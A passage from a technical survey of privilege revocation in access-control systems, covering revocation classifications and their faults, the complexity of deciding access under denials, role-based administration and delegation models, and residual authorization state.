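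This is probably because the framework has no equivalent of a denial. Certificates create privileges, and a revocation can only cancel a certificate that already exists. If B revokes D's certificate and C issues a new one the next day, the verifier finds a valid chain through C and has no record of B's objection. To keep D out, B would need a new kind of certificate that forbids access. D would have no reason to show it to a verifier, so B would have to deliver it separately to every verifier D might approach.

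Firozabadi and Sergot could encode dominance, perhaps because it does not require a denial, but applying it takes information about other people's certificates. Before a strong revocation by A can remove the certificates that B and C issued to D, someone has to find those certificates and check that B and C both depend on A. A database can look this up in its catalog, but when certificates are scattered among their holders, A may not know that B and C issued any.

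## Faults in the classified schemes and the cost of repairing them

Some of the eight schemes give results that conflict with their purpose, even when one catalog holds every grant. Cramer and Casini found several faults in the 2001 definitions that either remove access that should have survived or leave access that should have ended.

### Results that depend on who acts first

Their first example uses only the first two grants of the running graph, from A to B and from A to C. B plans to grant the privilege to C as well, while A plans a strong global deletion of its grant to B. If A acts first, B can no longer grant the privilege, and C keeps its grant from A. If B acts first, C holds grants from both A and B, and A's deletion then removes both.

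The step-by-step version of the scheme by Cramer and colleagues shows why:

1. The system deletes A's grant to B.
2. B no longer has the privilege, so the system deletes B's grant to C.
3. C has now lost a grant, so the system also deletes any grants to C from people who depend on A. A itself counts as one of them, because every chain that leads to A contains A.

So C loses access because it received a second grant. Cramer and Casini object that strong and weak revocations should differ only in how they treat other people's grants to B. B has no such grants here, yet a weak global deletion would have left C's access intact.

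The third step causes a problem in the full running graph even if B never grants C anything. When A strongly deletes its grant to B, D loses B's grant, and the system then removes C's grant to D because C depends on A. As a result, D, E, F and G lose access. A may have good reason to distrust B's choice of D, but C chose D too, and A has not withdrawn anything from C.

The effect of local revocations can also depend on the order in which they are carried out. Suppose that A grants the privilege to B, B to D, and D to E, with no other grants. B plans a global deletion of its grant to D, and A plans a strong local denial against D. If A acts first, E receives a replacement grant from A and keeps access after B's deletion. If B acts first, D and E both lose the privilege, and A's later denial cannot preserve E's access. Hagström and colleagues meant a deletion to leave no trace of the deleted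 grant, but when A acts first, E still has access that came from B's grant to D.

### Weak denials and strong deletions

Cramer and Casini argue that a weak resilient revocation is a contradiction. If B issues a weak denial against D, and C later grants D the privilege, resilience requires the denial to block C's grant, while weakness requires it to leave that grant in force. The denial could block a new grant from B, but B can choose not to make one.

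Hagström and colleagues defended weak denials as a way to suspend access temporarily. Cramer and Casini think a deletion could do this if the later grants stayed in the records, as they do under the persistent-edge rule in *ResidualAuth*.

The problem with strong deletions is that they can outlast the authority of the person who made them. Suppose A grants B the privilege and gives C the right to perform strong revocations. C uses a strong global deletion to remove B's access, which erases A's grant. Later, A decides that C cannot be trusted with this right and revokes it. B still has no access, because the catalog no longer contains A's grant, and someone has to notice and grant B the privilege again.

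If C had used a denial, A's grant would have stayed in the catalog, and the denial could have lost its effect when C lost its right. Cramer and Casini therefore replace strong deletions with non-resilient denials, which block existing grants but not later ones.

### A third level of dominance

Cramer and Casini adopt an earlier proposal to let the revoker choose among three levels of dominance, instead of giving either grants or denials precedence throughout a system. *Weak* keeps its meaning. The level Hagström and colleagues called strong is now called *predecessor takes precedence*, and a *strong* revocation now overrides every grantor, whether or not they depend on the revoker.

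The table shows what happens to D in the running graph, with A's direct grant from time 90 added.

| Dominance | B revokes D's privilege | A revokes D's privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | D keeps it through A and C | D keeps it through B and C |
| Predecessor takes precedence | D keeps it through A and C | D loses it |
| Strong | D loses it | D loses it |

Only the strong level lets B override C and even A, so it requires a separate right, similar to the one Bertino and colleagues suggested for denials.

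Weak revocations can be local or global but are never resilient. The other two levels allow every combination of propagation and resilience, which makes ten kinds of revocation in all.

### Four postulates

Cramer and Casini state four general requirements, called postulates, and test whole frameworks against them, because correcting one example at a time could leave similar faults undiscovered. They borrow this method from social choice theory, which uses it to compare voting rules.

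In the table, Π is a sequence of grants and revocations, F(Π) is the set of users who have access after it, and Π ⊕ a is the same sequence followed by action a.

| Postulate | In plain words | Precisely |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | A local revocation changes nobody's access except the target's. | If a is a local revocation of j's privilege, F(Π ⊕ a) ∪ {j} = F(Π) ∪ {j}. |
| Resilience Indifference | Resilience makes no difference until someone makes another grant. | If r and n are the resilient and non-resilient versions of one revocation, F(Π ⊕ r) = F(Π ⊕ n). |
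| Access from Revocation | A revocation gives nobody new access, unless it removes the right to perform strong revocations. | If a revokes anything other than that right, F(Π ⊕ a) ⊆ F(Π). |
| Timing Indifference | The order of two neighboring actions matters only when their meaning makes it matter. | F(Π₁ ⊕ a ⊕ b ⊕ Π₂) = F(Π₁ ⊕ b ⊕ a ⊕ Π₂), with the two exceptions below. |

Timing Indifference does not apply if one action is a local revocation and its target performs the other action. A local revocation preserves the grants its target has already made, so it matters whether a grant came before or after the revocation. It also does not apply if one action is a non-resilient revocation and both actions have the same target, since a later grant to that target is supposed to succeed.

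As written, the second exception excludes the example in which A denies D and B deletes its grant to D, although Cramer and Casini cite this example as a violation. The example becomes a real violation if A deletes its grant to B, instead of B deleting its grant to D, because the two revocations then have different targets and E still keeps access only if A denies D first.

Cramer and Casini report these results for four frameworks. The 2015 framework is an earlier revision by Cramer, Ambrossio and van Hertum.

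| Framework | Locality | Resilience Indifference | Access from Revocation | Timing Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, grants take precedence | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2001, denials take precedence | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2015 | yes | yes | yes | only for global revocations |
| 2017 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Resilience Indifference fails because of a rule that nothing may inactivate a denial. Suppose C has denied B access, and A then revokes C's right to issue denials. If A does this by deletion, the system also deletes C's denial and B regains access. If A instead issues a denial against C, C's denial remains in force and B stays blocked.

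The 2017 framework, DPR, meets all four postulates by adding two kinds of record. A *shield* protects a new grant from an older non-resilient denial. A *bridge* takes the target's place in the graph after a local revocation, so people further down keep their access. Cramer and Casini prove the result in a technical report.

The postulates are a useful check, but they are not enough to identify a good framework. A system that gave access only to the owner would satisfy all four.

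DPR also shares a drawback of the 1997 model. A global revocation of C's right ends even the justified denials that C issued. A local revocation preserves those denials because the bridge takes over both C's grants and C's denials.

### Several denials against one user

The postulates do not specify how denials from different people should combine. Under predecessor-takes-precedence, B's denial against E blocks D's grant to E unless D is independent of B, so the outcome depends on what "independent" means.

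Hagström and colleagues treat a user as independent of B if any chain of grants from the owner reaches that user without passing through B. Cramer and colleagues point out that this counts chains containing blocked grants. Suppose that, in the running graph, A denies the privilege to C and B denies it to E. C's grant no longer works, so D now has the privilege only through B. But the chain from A through C to D is still in the records, so D counts as independent of B and E keeps access. That chain gives D no authority, so it should not protect E from B's denial.

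Aucher and colleagues corrected this by counting only active chains. D then depends on B, and E loses access.

Their correction still fails when B and C both deny E the privilege and A denies nobody. Only two chains lead to E, one through B and D and the other through C and D. Each includes someone who has denied E the privilege, so E should be blocked. But the system tests the two denials separately. D is independent of B because of the chain through C, and independent of C because of the chain through B. Neither denial blocks D's grant, so E and G can still read the table.

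Cramer and colleagues adopt a definition that takes the denials together. A user has access only if there is a *good* chain of grants from the owner to that user. A chain is good if nobody in it has denied the privilege to themselves or to anyone later in the chain. Formally, a chain v₀, v₁, …, vₙ is good if v₀ is the owner, each vᵢ has granted the privilege to vᵢ₊₁, and no vᵢ has issued a denial against any vⱼ with i ≤ j.

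| Definition | What makes D independent | E's access if A denies C and B denies E | E's access if B and C both deny E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagström and colleagues | Any chain that avoids the denier | keeps it | keeps it |
| Aucher and colleagues | An active chain that avoids the denier | loses it | keeps it |
| Cramer and colleagues | An active chain that avoids everyone who has denied E | loses it | loses it |

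If only B denies E, the chain through C is still good and E keeps access.

### Why the safe definition is expensive

Under either earlier definition, deciding whether a user has access takes time at most proportional to the square of the number of users. Cramer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete under the safe definition.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class *NP* if a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is *NP-complete* if a computer can also translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described as unsolved in late November 2026.

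Deciding access is in NP because a good chain proves that a user has access, and a given chain can be checked quickly. Finding one can be much harder. An ordinary search for a path from the owner only has to record which users it has reached, but here it also matters how it reached them. If B has denied E access, a chain that reached D through C can continue to E, but one that reached D through B cannot. The number of possible chains can grow exponentially with the number of users.

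The proof translates a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about access. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with three terms, and each term is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some choice of true or false for every variable makes at least one term true in each clause. For example:

(a₁ or a₂ or a₃) and (not a₁ or a₂ or not a₃)

The translation builds a grant graph in two parts:

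1. For each variable, the graph has one user who represents "true" and one who represents "false". The owner grants the privilege to both users for the first variable, and each of them grants it to both users for the next. A chain passes through one user from each pair, which amounts to choosing a value for every variable.
2. For each clause, the graph has three users, one for each term. A chain must pass through one of the three before it can reach the next clause.

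Each user from the first part denies the privilege to every clause user whose term conflicts with the chosen value. For instance, the user for "a₁ is true" denies the privilege to the clause user for "not a₁". A good chain to the last user in the graph therefore exists exactly when some choice of values satisfies all the clauses.

In the example, one good chain makes a₁ true and the other two variables false. It then passes through "a₁" in the first clause and "not a₃" in the second. If it passed through "not a₁" in the second clause instead, it would contain a denial and not be good.

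The graph has at most 10n + 2 users for n clauses, so the translation is quick. A fast method for deciding access in every graph would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Real grant graphs may rarely look like this one, but the proof covers only the worst case and doesn't show how often slow cases would occur.

### Restrictions that make the problem tractable

Cramer and colleagues describe two restrictions that guarantee a polynomial running time.

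A system can limit every chain to at most m users and then try every possible sequence of that length, which takes O(nᵐ) time for n users. This is polynomial for a fixed m but can still be slow. With 1,000 users and a limit of five, nᵐ is 10¹⁵. Fixing the owner at one end and the requester at the other reduces this to about 10⁹ sequences, and following only grants that exist should reduce it much further. A limit of five would be just enough for the running graph, whose longest chain goes from A through B, D and E to G.

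The other restriction arranges users in a tree, like a company in which everyone except the head has exactly one direct boss. Only a direct boss may grant someone the privilege, but anyone higher in the same line may deny it. Each user then has only one possible chain, and checking it takes O(n²) time, where n is now the user's depth in the tree. This is very fast, but it rules out the running graph, because B and C could not both be D's boss. More generally, the tree prevents a user from having two independent grantors, which is the source of many of the hard questions about revocation.

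Cramer and colleagues also suggest a procedure for systems that cannot accept either restriction. Anyone who issues a denial must explain it to the owner, who either issues the same denial or rejects it, and the original denial is then removed. Once only the owner's denials remain, a chain's route no longer matters, because every chain starts with the owner. The system can then update its list of authorized users in at most cubic time. While another user's denial awaits a decision, some requests may take much longer. The procedure works well if the owner responds quickly, but it could give the owner of a busy table a lot of work.

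### Strong denials and mutual blocking

Strong denials avoid the complexity problem for a similar reason. They block the target on every chain, so the system does not need to know which route a chain took. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Autoepistemic Logic*, showed that deciding access under strong global denials takes polynomial time.

However, these denials can produce a paradox. Suppose B and C issue strong denials against each other in the running graph. B's denial works only if B has access, and B has access only if C's denial does not work. The same is true with the names reversed. By symmetry, B and C should be treated alike, but the rule can't consistently give access to both or to neither.

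The 2001 paper does not discuss this case, and the 2015 framework forbids graphs in which it could occur. The 2017 framework leaves the status of B and C undecided and refuses access to both until A resolves the conflict. D also loses access, even though D would have a valid grant whether A decided in favor of B or C. Cramer and colleagues defend this on the principle that a system should determine where a user's authority comes from before giving access.

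This is the cautious choice, but in the running graph it also blocks E, F and G, so a dispute between two managers would stop everyone except the owner from reading the table. A can prevent this by giving only one manager the right to issue strong denials.

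## Revocation in role-based administration and delegation models

In every scheme so far, one person gives a privilege to another, and a revocation must account for who gave what to whom. Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches privileges to *roles*, such as engineer or project lead, and users get them by becoming members of a role. An administrator can often revoke a membership without considering who granted it. But a user who loses one role may still have all its privileges through another, so a revocation can succeed without changing what the user can do.

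### A role hierarchy and two ways to join it

Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, use the roles of an engineering department as their example. Part of that hierarchy is enough to compare the models:

```
              director
                 |
            project lead
            /          \
     production       quality
      engineer        engineer
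            \          /
              engineer
                 |
         department member
```

Each role is *senior* to the roles below it and inherits their privileges. A project lead can therefore do everything that production engineers, quality engineers and ordinary engineers can. A production engineer has none of the privileges that belong only to quality engineers.

A user is an *explicit* member of a role if a record assigns the user to it. Explicit members of a role are also *implicit* members of every role below it in the hierarchy, because they inherit those roles' privileges. A user can be both kinds of member at once. For example, an engineer promoted to production engineer is both an explicit and an implicit member of the engineer role if nobody deletes the old record.

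Users can join a role by assignment or by delegation. In an *assignment*, an administrator, such as a security officer, adds the user through an administrative role that is separate from the roles in the diagram. In a *delegation*, an ordinary member shares their own role with another user, perhaps to cover a holiday. Zhang, Ahn and Chu (2003), in *A Rule-Based Framework for Role-Based Delegation and Revocation*, distinguish the two because both immediately add a member to the role. A security officer can make someone a project lead without having the authority to lead a project, whereas a delegator can share only authority they already have.

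### ARBAC97: revocation by any responsible administrator

A large company may have thousands of roles and tens of thousands of users, which is too many for one small team to manage. ARBAC97 (short for "administrative RBAC '97") divides the work among several administrators and limits what each of them can do. For the membership of roles, it uses two relations:

- **can_assign(x, c, Z)** means that members of the administrative role x can add any user who meets condition c to any role in the set Z.
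- **can_revoke(x, Z)** means that members of x can remove any user from any role in Z.

Members of an administrative role senior to x have the same powers. In the example from Sandhu and colleagues, the relations produce these limits:

| Administrator | Roles they can add users to | Condition on the user | Roles they can remove users from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project security officer | engineer, production engineer, quality engineer | already a department member | the same three |
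| Department security officer | the same three and project lead | already a department member | the same four |
| Senior security officer | all six roles | already an employee, and a department member for any role above that | all six |

The right to revoke does not depend on who made the assignment. Suppose Alice, a project security officer, makes Bob a production engineer and then moves to a different job. Under System R's rule, removing Alice's authority would also remove Bob's. Sandhu and colleagues see no reason for this, because Alice added Bob to meet an organizational need, not as a personal favor, and the need remains after she leaves. Another administrator, Dorothy, takes over Alice's responsibilities, including the power to remove Bob.

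They apply the same reasoning to a user with two grantors. If Alice and another administrator, Charlie, have both made Bob a production engineer, and Bob then moves to a different project, Alice, Charlie or Dorothy can remove him with a single command. The model stores memberships as a set of user-role pairs, so the two assignments leave only one pair to delete.

This simplifies revocation, since there is no chain of grants through which it could cascade from one user to another. It also depends on administrators acting for the organization. If Alice took bribes to put friends into the production engineer role, dismissing her would leave them in the role, and the stored pairs would not show which members she had added. Someone would have to find them in a separate log, if one existed.

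### Weak and strong revocation in ARBAC97

The basic operation in ARBAC97 is *weak revocation*, which deletes a user's explicit membership of one role and no other. The table shows the effect on Bob, who is also an explicit department member throughout.

| Bob's explicit engineering roles | Role that Alice weakly revokes | What Bob can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| engineer and production engineer | engineer | everything he could do before |
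| engineer and production engineer | production engineer | the work of an ordinary engineer |
| production engineer | engineer | everything he could do before |
| production engineer | production engineer | only what every department member can do |

In the first row, Alice's command succeeds and the system deletes the record that makes Bob an engineer. But Bob is still a production engineer, and production engineers inherit every privilege of engineers, so he can still open the engineers' files. If somebody later removes Bob from the production engineer role, he will also lose the engineers' privileges, which he would have kept if Alice had not acted.

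In the third row, Bob was never an explicit engineer, so there is no record to delete and the command does nothing.

A *strong revocation* removes the user from the chosen role and from every role senior to it. The system does this by weakly revoking each explicit membership the user has in those roles. If any of these revocations is outside the administrator's authority, none takes effect.

Sandhu and colleagues give an example in which Alice strongly revokes the engineer role from four users. Bob loses engineer and production engineer. Cathy loses both of those roles and quality engineer. Dave keeps all his roles because he is also a project lead, and Alice cannot remove anyone from that role. Eve, a director, also keeps all her roles. A department security officer could have removed Dave from the engineer role, but only a senior security officer could have removed Eve.

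The model also allows a variant that carries out the steps within the administrator's authority and skips the rest. For Dave, it would delete three memberships but leave him as project lead, with the same privileges as before. An officer who saw three successful deletions might well think Dave had lost access. The all-or-nothing version seems safer because if it fails, Alice at least knows to ask somebody more senior.

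### When the original condition no longer holds

Suppose Alice adds Bob to the production engineer role, which she can do only because he is a department member. A senior security officer, Charles, later revokes Bob's department membership. In System R, revoking a grant also removes any grant that could not have succeeded without it. In ARBAC97, Bob stays a production engineer because the membership condition has to hold only when the role is assigned.

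Whether this is the right result depends on why Charles acted. If Bob has to leave the department at once, Sandhu and colleagues recommend a strong revocation, which also removes him from every engineering role. If Bob is leaving gradually, Charles can use a weak revocation and let the project's own officers remove Bob from its roles as he finishes his work. This is one of the few designs in which the reason for a revocation determines which command to use.

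During this gradual departure, Alice could still give Bob a new role in the department he is leaving. Bob remains an implicit member of the department because his production engineer role inherits from the department role, and the model counts implicit membership when it checks a condition. Sandhu and colleagues suggest preventing such assignments with a special role called "engineering frozen". Charles puts Bob in this role, and every assignment to an engineering role requires that the user not be a member of it. Unlike a negative authorization, membership of the frozen role stops only new assignments, so Bob can carry on with his current work.

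Sandhu and colleagues considered adding conditions to can_revoke as well. In their example, engineering's security officer could remove users from sales roles if those users also belonged to the engineering department. This would help if someone had transferred from sales to engineering but was spending too much time on their old job. But if sales had the same power over engineering roles, the result could depend on which department acted first. Sandhu and colleagues left such conditions out because they had no theory or evidence for judging whether the conditions would be useful.

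### Removing a privilege from a role

An administrator can also revoke a privilege from a role instead of removing a user from it. Strong revocation then works down the hierarchy, not up, because roles inherit privileges from the roles below them.

For example, suppose the project lead and engineer roles each have an explicit right to read test results. A weak revocation from the project lead role changes nothing in practice, since project leads still inherit the right from engineers. A strong revocation removes it from the project lead role and every role below, so engineers lose it too. To stop only the project leads from reading the results, an administrator would have to change the hierarchy or move the right to a role that project leads do not inherit from.

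### RBDM0: delegation for a limited time

Under ARBAC97, Dave cannot lend his role to a colleague while he is away, so he has to ask a security officer. In *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions*, Barka and Sandhu (2000) designed RBDM0, a simple model that lets users lend their roles themselves. It has no role hierarchy, so the roles in the diagram inherit nothing from each other.

Each role has two kinds of members. Administrators add the *original members*, and original members add the *delegated members*. Nobody can be both in the same role. A relation called can-delegate determines who can receive a role. If it contains the pair (project lead, quality engineer), any original project lead can delegate the project lead role to any original quality engineer.

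Suppose Dave and Nora are original project leads, and Dave delegates the role to Cathy, a quality engineer, for two weeks. Three limits apply:

- Cathy receives all the privileges of a project lead, because RBDM0 does not allow anyone to delegate part of a role.
- Cathy cannot delegate the role to anyone else.
- Cathy's membership ends automatically after two weeks. Every delegation has a duration, which the delegator chooses.

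Any original project lead can also remove Cathy before the two weeks are up. This rule is grant-independent, so Nora can remove Cathy just as Dave can, even though Nora played no part in the delegation. The rule needs no separate can-revoke relation because only one role is involved.

Barka and Sandhu see expiry as useful but insufficient. It needs no action from anyone, and the system need not keep track of the delegator. But the delegator may choose too long or too short a period, and a dishonest delegate can do great harm before the period ends. They therefore combine expiry with revocation by any original member, so that the first one to notice a problem can act. They object that letting any original member revoke can cause conflict, since Nora might remove someone whom Dave still needs.

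A possible extension would allow only the delegator to revoke. According to Barka and Sandhu, this would give more control over the process and prevent such conflicts, but it would have several costs:

- The system would have to record who delegated each role, which is cumbersome with many users.
- A delegate's misconduct could continue for longer.
- The designers would have to decide what happens if Dave loses the project lead role, or if Cathy loses the quality engineer role that made her eligible.
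- If several people could delegate the same role to Cathy, the system would have to deal with multiple sources.
- Revocations might have to cascade, which they call awkward.

The case for letting any original member revoke seems stronger for short delegations like Dave's. People often delegate because they are about to be away, so the delegator may be the hardest person to reach when something goes wrong. If Nora removes Cathy unnecessarily, Dave can delegate the role to Cathy again with one command, although Nora could then remove her again. *Scalable Role-based Access Control Using The EOS Blockchain* (2020), which describes a system that stores role memberships on a blockchain, gives the same main reason for letting original members revoke: a delegate may behave badly.

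The rule works less well for a role with only one original member. If Dave were the only project lead and became unreachable, nobody else in the model could remove Cathy before the delegation expired. A practical system would probably let a security officer remove her.

Barka and Sandhu outline further extensions. Administrators could mark some privileges as non-delegable, so that Cathy could approve designs but not, say, staff salaries. The model could also allow a second step of delegation by adding a third class of members, those who received the role from a delegated member.

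They also consider role hierarchies. Delegating a role to someone senior is useless, because that person already inherits it. Delegating to someone junior makes sense only for part of a role, because delegating all of it would in effect shrink the hierarchy. They find delegation across departments the most useful, such as when a sales manager lets an auditor act in a sales role. Barka and Sandhu extended RBDM0 to role hierarchies in a later model, RBDM1.

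### RDM2000: delegation through several people

Zhang and colleagues built RDM2000 for situations in which a delegate needs to involve other people. It supports a role hierarchy and multistep delegation. In their example, a director in a police department delegates a role to a project leader, who then delegates a junior role to staff.

A rule of the form can_delegate(r, c, n) lets members of role r, or of a role senior to it, delegate r or a junior role to anyone who meets condition c. The number n is the maximum depth. An original member has depth 0, that member's delegate has depth 1, and so on. Someone can delegate only if their depth is less than n. Each delegator also decides whether the recipient may delegate further. This helps limit how many people are added, because the maximum depth limits the length of a chain but not how many people each person can add.

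To see how revocation works, take the users A, B, D and E from the running graph and let the project lead role replace the select privilege. A is an original project lead. A delegates the role to B, B to D, and D to E, with a maximum depth of 3. E's *delegation path* is the list of memberships that leads back to A:

E → D → B → A

All the paths that lead back to the same original membership form a *delegation tree*.

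RDM2000 expresses its policies as logical rules. A grant-dependent revocation, in which only the delegator can revoke, must satisfy this one:

```
der_can_revokeGD(u, r, u′, r′, option) ←
    active(u, r, s) &
    can_revokeGD(r′) &
    equals((u, r), prior(u′, r′))
```

The line before the arrow is the conclusion, that user u, acting in role r, can remove user u′ from role r′. It holds if all three conditions do:

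1. u has activated role r in the current session, s.
2. The organization's policy permits grant-dependent revocation of r′.
3. u, in role r, is the person who directly delegated r′ to u′. The function *prior* finds the previous entry in the path.

The option sets whether the revocation cascades and whether it is strong or weak. Under the rule, A can remove B, because the entry before B is A, but not D, because the entry before D is B.

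Grant-independent revocation could let A remove D or E directly, but Zhang and colleagues describe it in two different ways. In one description, any original member of the delegating role can revoke, as in RBDM0. In the other, anyone earlier in the delegation path can revoke, and their worked example follows this version. If Nora is an original project lead outside the path, A and Nora can remove E under the first version, while A, B and D can do so under the second.

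The formal rule doesn't settle the question. Its last condition, as printed, requires somebody to be on the path but doesn't require that person to be the revoker. Copying it literally would let people who had nothing to do with the delegation remove E. The path version seems better for long chains because it gives the power of removal to people who helped bring E in. The other version is better if the people on the path may be colluding.

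### A cascade through three steps

Suppose A revokes B's role with a weak cascading revocation. Once the rule above authorizes the command, a separate rule removes any user whose path includes someone who lost the role through a cascading revocation.

| User | Delegation path | Why the user loses the role |
|---|---|---|
| B | B → A | A revokes it directly |
| D | D → B → A | the path includes B |
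| E | E → D → B → A | the path includes B |

A system can do this eagerly or lazily. An eager system removes B, D and E at once, which requires searching the delegation paths and can be difficult when the records are spread over several machines. A lazy system removes only B. When D or E next tries to activate the project lead role, the system checks the path, finds that B's membership is no longer valid, and denies the request.

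If A chooses a non-cascading revocation instead, only B loses the role. This leaves a gap in the tree between A and D, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that A could take over B's delegations. D's path then becomes D → A, much as in the non-cascading revocation of Bertino and colleagues.

The takeover can give E more power than before, which A may not expect when trying to reduce the number of project leads. E was at depth 3, the maximum, and so could not delegate the role. Removing B moves E to depth 2, where E can delegate the role to someone new if D had permitted further delegation. A system could avoid this by recording each member's original depth and continuing to use it after a takeover.

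Time limits on delegations are optional in RDM2000. A delegator who sets one must also choose the type of revocation that happens when it expires. In an example from the police prototype, a project leader gives a reserve officer a role for 30 days, allows further delegation, and chooses weak non-cascading revocation at the end. If the reserve officer delegated the role to someone else on day 29 without a time limit, that person would keep it after day 30. Cascading revocation would probably be better for a temporary helper, since the people a helper brings in are usually temporary too.

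### A second delegator and a missing root

The full running graph cannot arise in RDM2000 because Zhang and colleagues assume, to simplify their discussion, that nobody can delegate a role to a user who is already a member of it. B delegates the role to D at time 40, so the system refuses C's delegation to D at time 60, and every later delegation by D depends on B alone.

With the maximum depth raised to 4 so that E can delegate to G, a cascading revocation by B removes D, E, F and G. In System R, B's revocation removed only E and G, and under SQL's reachability rule it removed nobody. C still wants D to have the role, but must notice the loss and delegate it again, and D must then do the same for E and F. The assumption keeps the paths simple but causes considerable over-revocation.

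After a revocation, the algorithm in Negrello and Wainer's *Revogação com Downgrade* ("revocation with downgrade") looks for other delegation chains that still reach each user. The user keeps the largest set of rights those chains support, so a user whose remaining chain carries fewer rights loses only the difference. If C had been able to delegate to D, D could have kept whatever rights C gave.

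Zhang and colleagues leave open what should happen to the delegation tree when the user at its root loses the role. Suppose a security officer removes A from the project lead role. B, D and E all have the role because A delegated it, but A got it from an administrator, not by delegation.

ARBAC97's argument for keeping Bob after Alice leaves does not settle this case. Alice added Bob because the organization needed a production engineer, whereas A may have delegated the role only so that B could do A's work. If A no longer has that work, B has less reason to keep the role. Ending the delegations therefore seems a sensible default, with an option for the officer to convert useful ones into assignments first. Automatic deletion could still do damage if B has been running a project for months.

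### Workflow delegation and a comparison

It can be more natural for a delegation to end with a task than on a set date. If Dave asks Cathy to approve one invoice, the need for the delegation ends with the approval, whether that takes an hour or a month. *DW-RBAC* (Wainer, Kumar and Barthelmess, 2007) adds delegation to workflow systems, the software that organizations use to route tasks. In an ordinary role-based workflow, people can perform a task only if their own roles, or roles they inherit, give them the necessary privileges. The extended model lets one user delegate to another and revoke the delegation when it is no longer required, and it formally defines how users make, accept, carry out and revoke delegations.

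The other models differ as follows:

| | ARBAC97 | RBDM0 | RDM2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds a member | An administrator | An original member | An original member, or a delegate who may delegate further |
| Role hierarchy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delegation by the new member | Not included | Not allowed | Up to the maximum depth |
| Who can revoke | Any administrator with authority over the role | Any original member | The delegator, or others if the policy allows |
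| Effect on other users | None | None | A cascade removes everyone further down the path |
| Expiry | Not included | Always | Optional |
| If the person who added the member loses their own authority | The member stays | The member stays until expiry or revocation | A cascade removes the member if that person was a delegate, but the case of an original member is open |

### Two meanings of "strong"

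"Strong revocation" has different meanings in ARBAC97 and in the 2001 classification by Hagström and colleagues. In ARBAC97, it removes one user from several roles, while in the 2001 classification it removes several people's grants of one privilege, as long as those grantors depend on the revoker.

Suppose a system records who granted each role. A, B and C have each made D a quality engineer, and B and C both got their authority from A. Someone independent of A has also made D a project lead. If A performs a strong revocation in the 2001 sense, the system deletes all three quality engineer grants but leaves D as project lead. As project lead, D still inherits every privilege of a quality engineer, so D's access has not changed. A strong revocation in ARBAC97 would remove D from both roles if the administrator had authority over both.

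The word "weak" is just as misleading. In the 2001 classification, a weak revocation leaves other people's grants in place, but in ARBAC97 it ends a user's explicit membership no matter how many administrators assigned it. ARBAC97's weak revocation therefore affects other grantors more than the 2001 classification's strong revocation, which does not affect grantors who are independent of the revoker.

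In RDM2000, Zhang and colleagues cite the 2001 classification and borrow its term "dominance", but they define strong and weak revocation by role membership, as ARBAC97 does. Their strong revocation is narrower than ARBAC97's because it removes a user from senior roles only where those memberships were delegated. If a security officer had made D a project lead, D would keep that role after a strong revocation of D's delegated quality engineer role, and through it all the privileges that the revoker meant to remove. The role-based meaning has remained in use, and *Scalable Role-based Access Control Using The EOS Blockchain* defines strong revocation as removing a user from both a junior role and the role senior to it.

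## What a system must remember to revoke correctly

ARBAC97 only has to store which users belong to which roles, because revocation does not depend on who added them. When users or agents can pass on a privilege and revocations can cascade, a system needs more than a list of who has access today, which is why System R had to record grantors. *ResidualAuth* (Choi et al., 2026) works out how much a system must remember and tests whether language models can keep track of that information.

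### Same access, different futures

In the paper's opening example, an administrator grants a privilege to Agent 1, which grants it to Agent 2. Agent 2 then receives a second grant, from the administrator in one history and from Agent 1 again in the other. Both agents have access in both histories.

The administrator then revokes Agent 1's privilege. In the first history, Agent 2 keeps its access through the administrator's direct grant. In the second, both of Agent 2's grants came from Agent 1, so Agent 2 loses access.

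The system needs a record of which grants were made directly. A record of who can reach whom through chains of grants would be the same in both histories, because in each one chains lead from the administrator to both agents and from Agent 1 to Agent 2. Direct grants also matter in the running graph. If A also granted the privilege to D, nobody would gain access and no new pair of users would be connected. But if B and C then both revoked D's privilege, D would keep it only because of A's grant.

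A system must also remember grants outside the chain that an agent can present for itself. Suppose an owner grants a privilege to P, Q and V, and Q may also have granted it to P. Either way, V's only chain is the direct grant from the owner. If the owner then revokes the privilege from V and P, P can grant it to V only if P still has the grant from Q. V's chain would not have shown that grant.

### Residual authorization state

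The *residual authorization state* is what a system must know about the past to judge every possible future action correctly. Formally, for a history h of grants, revocations and uses, let

ρ(h) = {z : h followed by z is valid}

where z is any sequence of later actions. Two histories have the same residual state if ρ is the same for both.

In the model behind this definition, one right covers both using a resource and sharing it. Agents need this right to use the resource, grant the right to others or revoke a grant they made. They hold the right as long as at least one chain of grants leads from the owner to them. Revoking a grant that does not exist has no effect. A sequence of actions is valid if every action is allowed when it happens.

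A system that never makes mistakes needs exactly one internal state for each residual state. If it treated two histories with different residual states as the same, some later sequence would be valid after only one of them, and the system would be wrong about the other. Remembering the residual state is enough to determine whether any later action is valid. This standard argument from automata theory is known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

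### Counting histories that look the same

Choi and colleagues proved that a very large number of residual states can share the same access and the same reachability. Let N be the number of agents other than the owner, and call the owner v₀ and the agents v₁ to v_N. The proof has four steps:

1. Each member of the sequence grants the right to the next, which forms a chain from v₀ to v_N. Everyone now has access, and each member can reach all the later ones.
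2. Any member can also grant the right directly to someone two or more places further along. These shortcuts do not change who can reach whom. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, and each may be present or absent, so there are 2^(N(N−1)/2) different graphs.
3. To find out whether the shortcut from vᵢ to vⱼ exists, everyone before vⱼ except vᵢ revokes any grant they made to vⱼ. They can all do this because the chain still gives them the right.
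4. vⱼ then tries to use the right. This succeeds only if the shortcut exists, because nobody after vⱼ grants anything to vⱼ or to anyone before it.

Any two of these graphs differ in at least one shortcut, so some sequence of revocations followed by a use is valid for one but not the other. Each graph therefore has a different residual state.

With three agents, the chain is v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₃ and there are three possible shortcuts:

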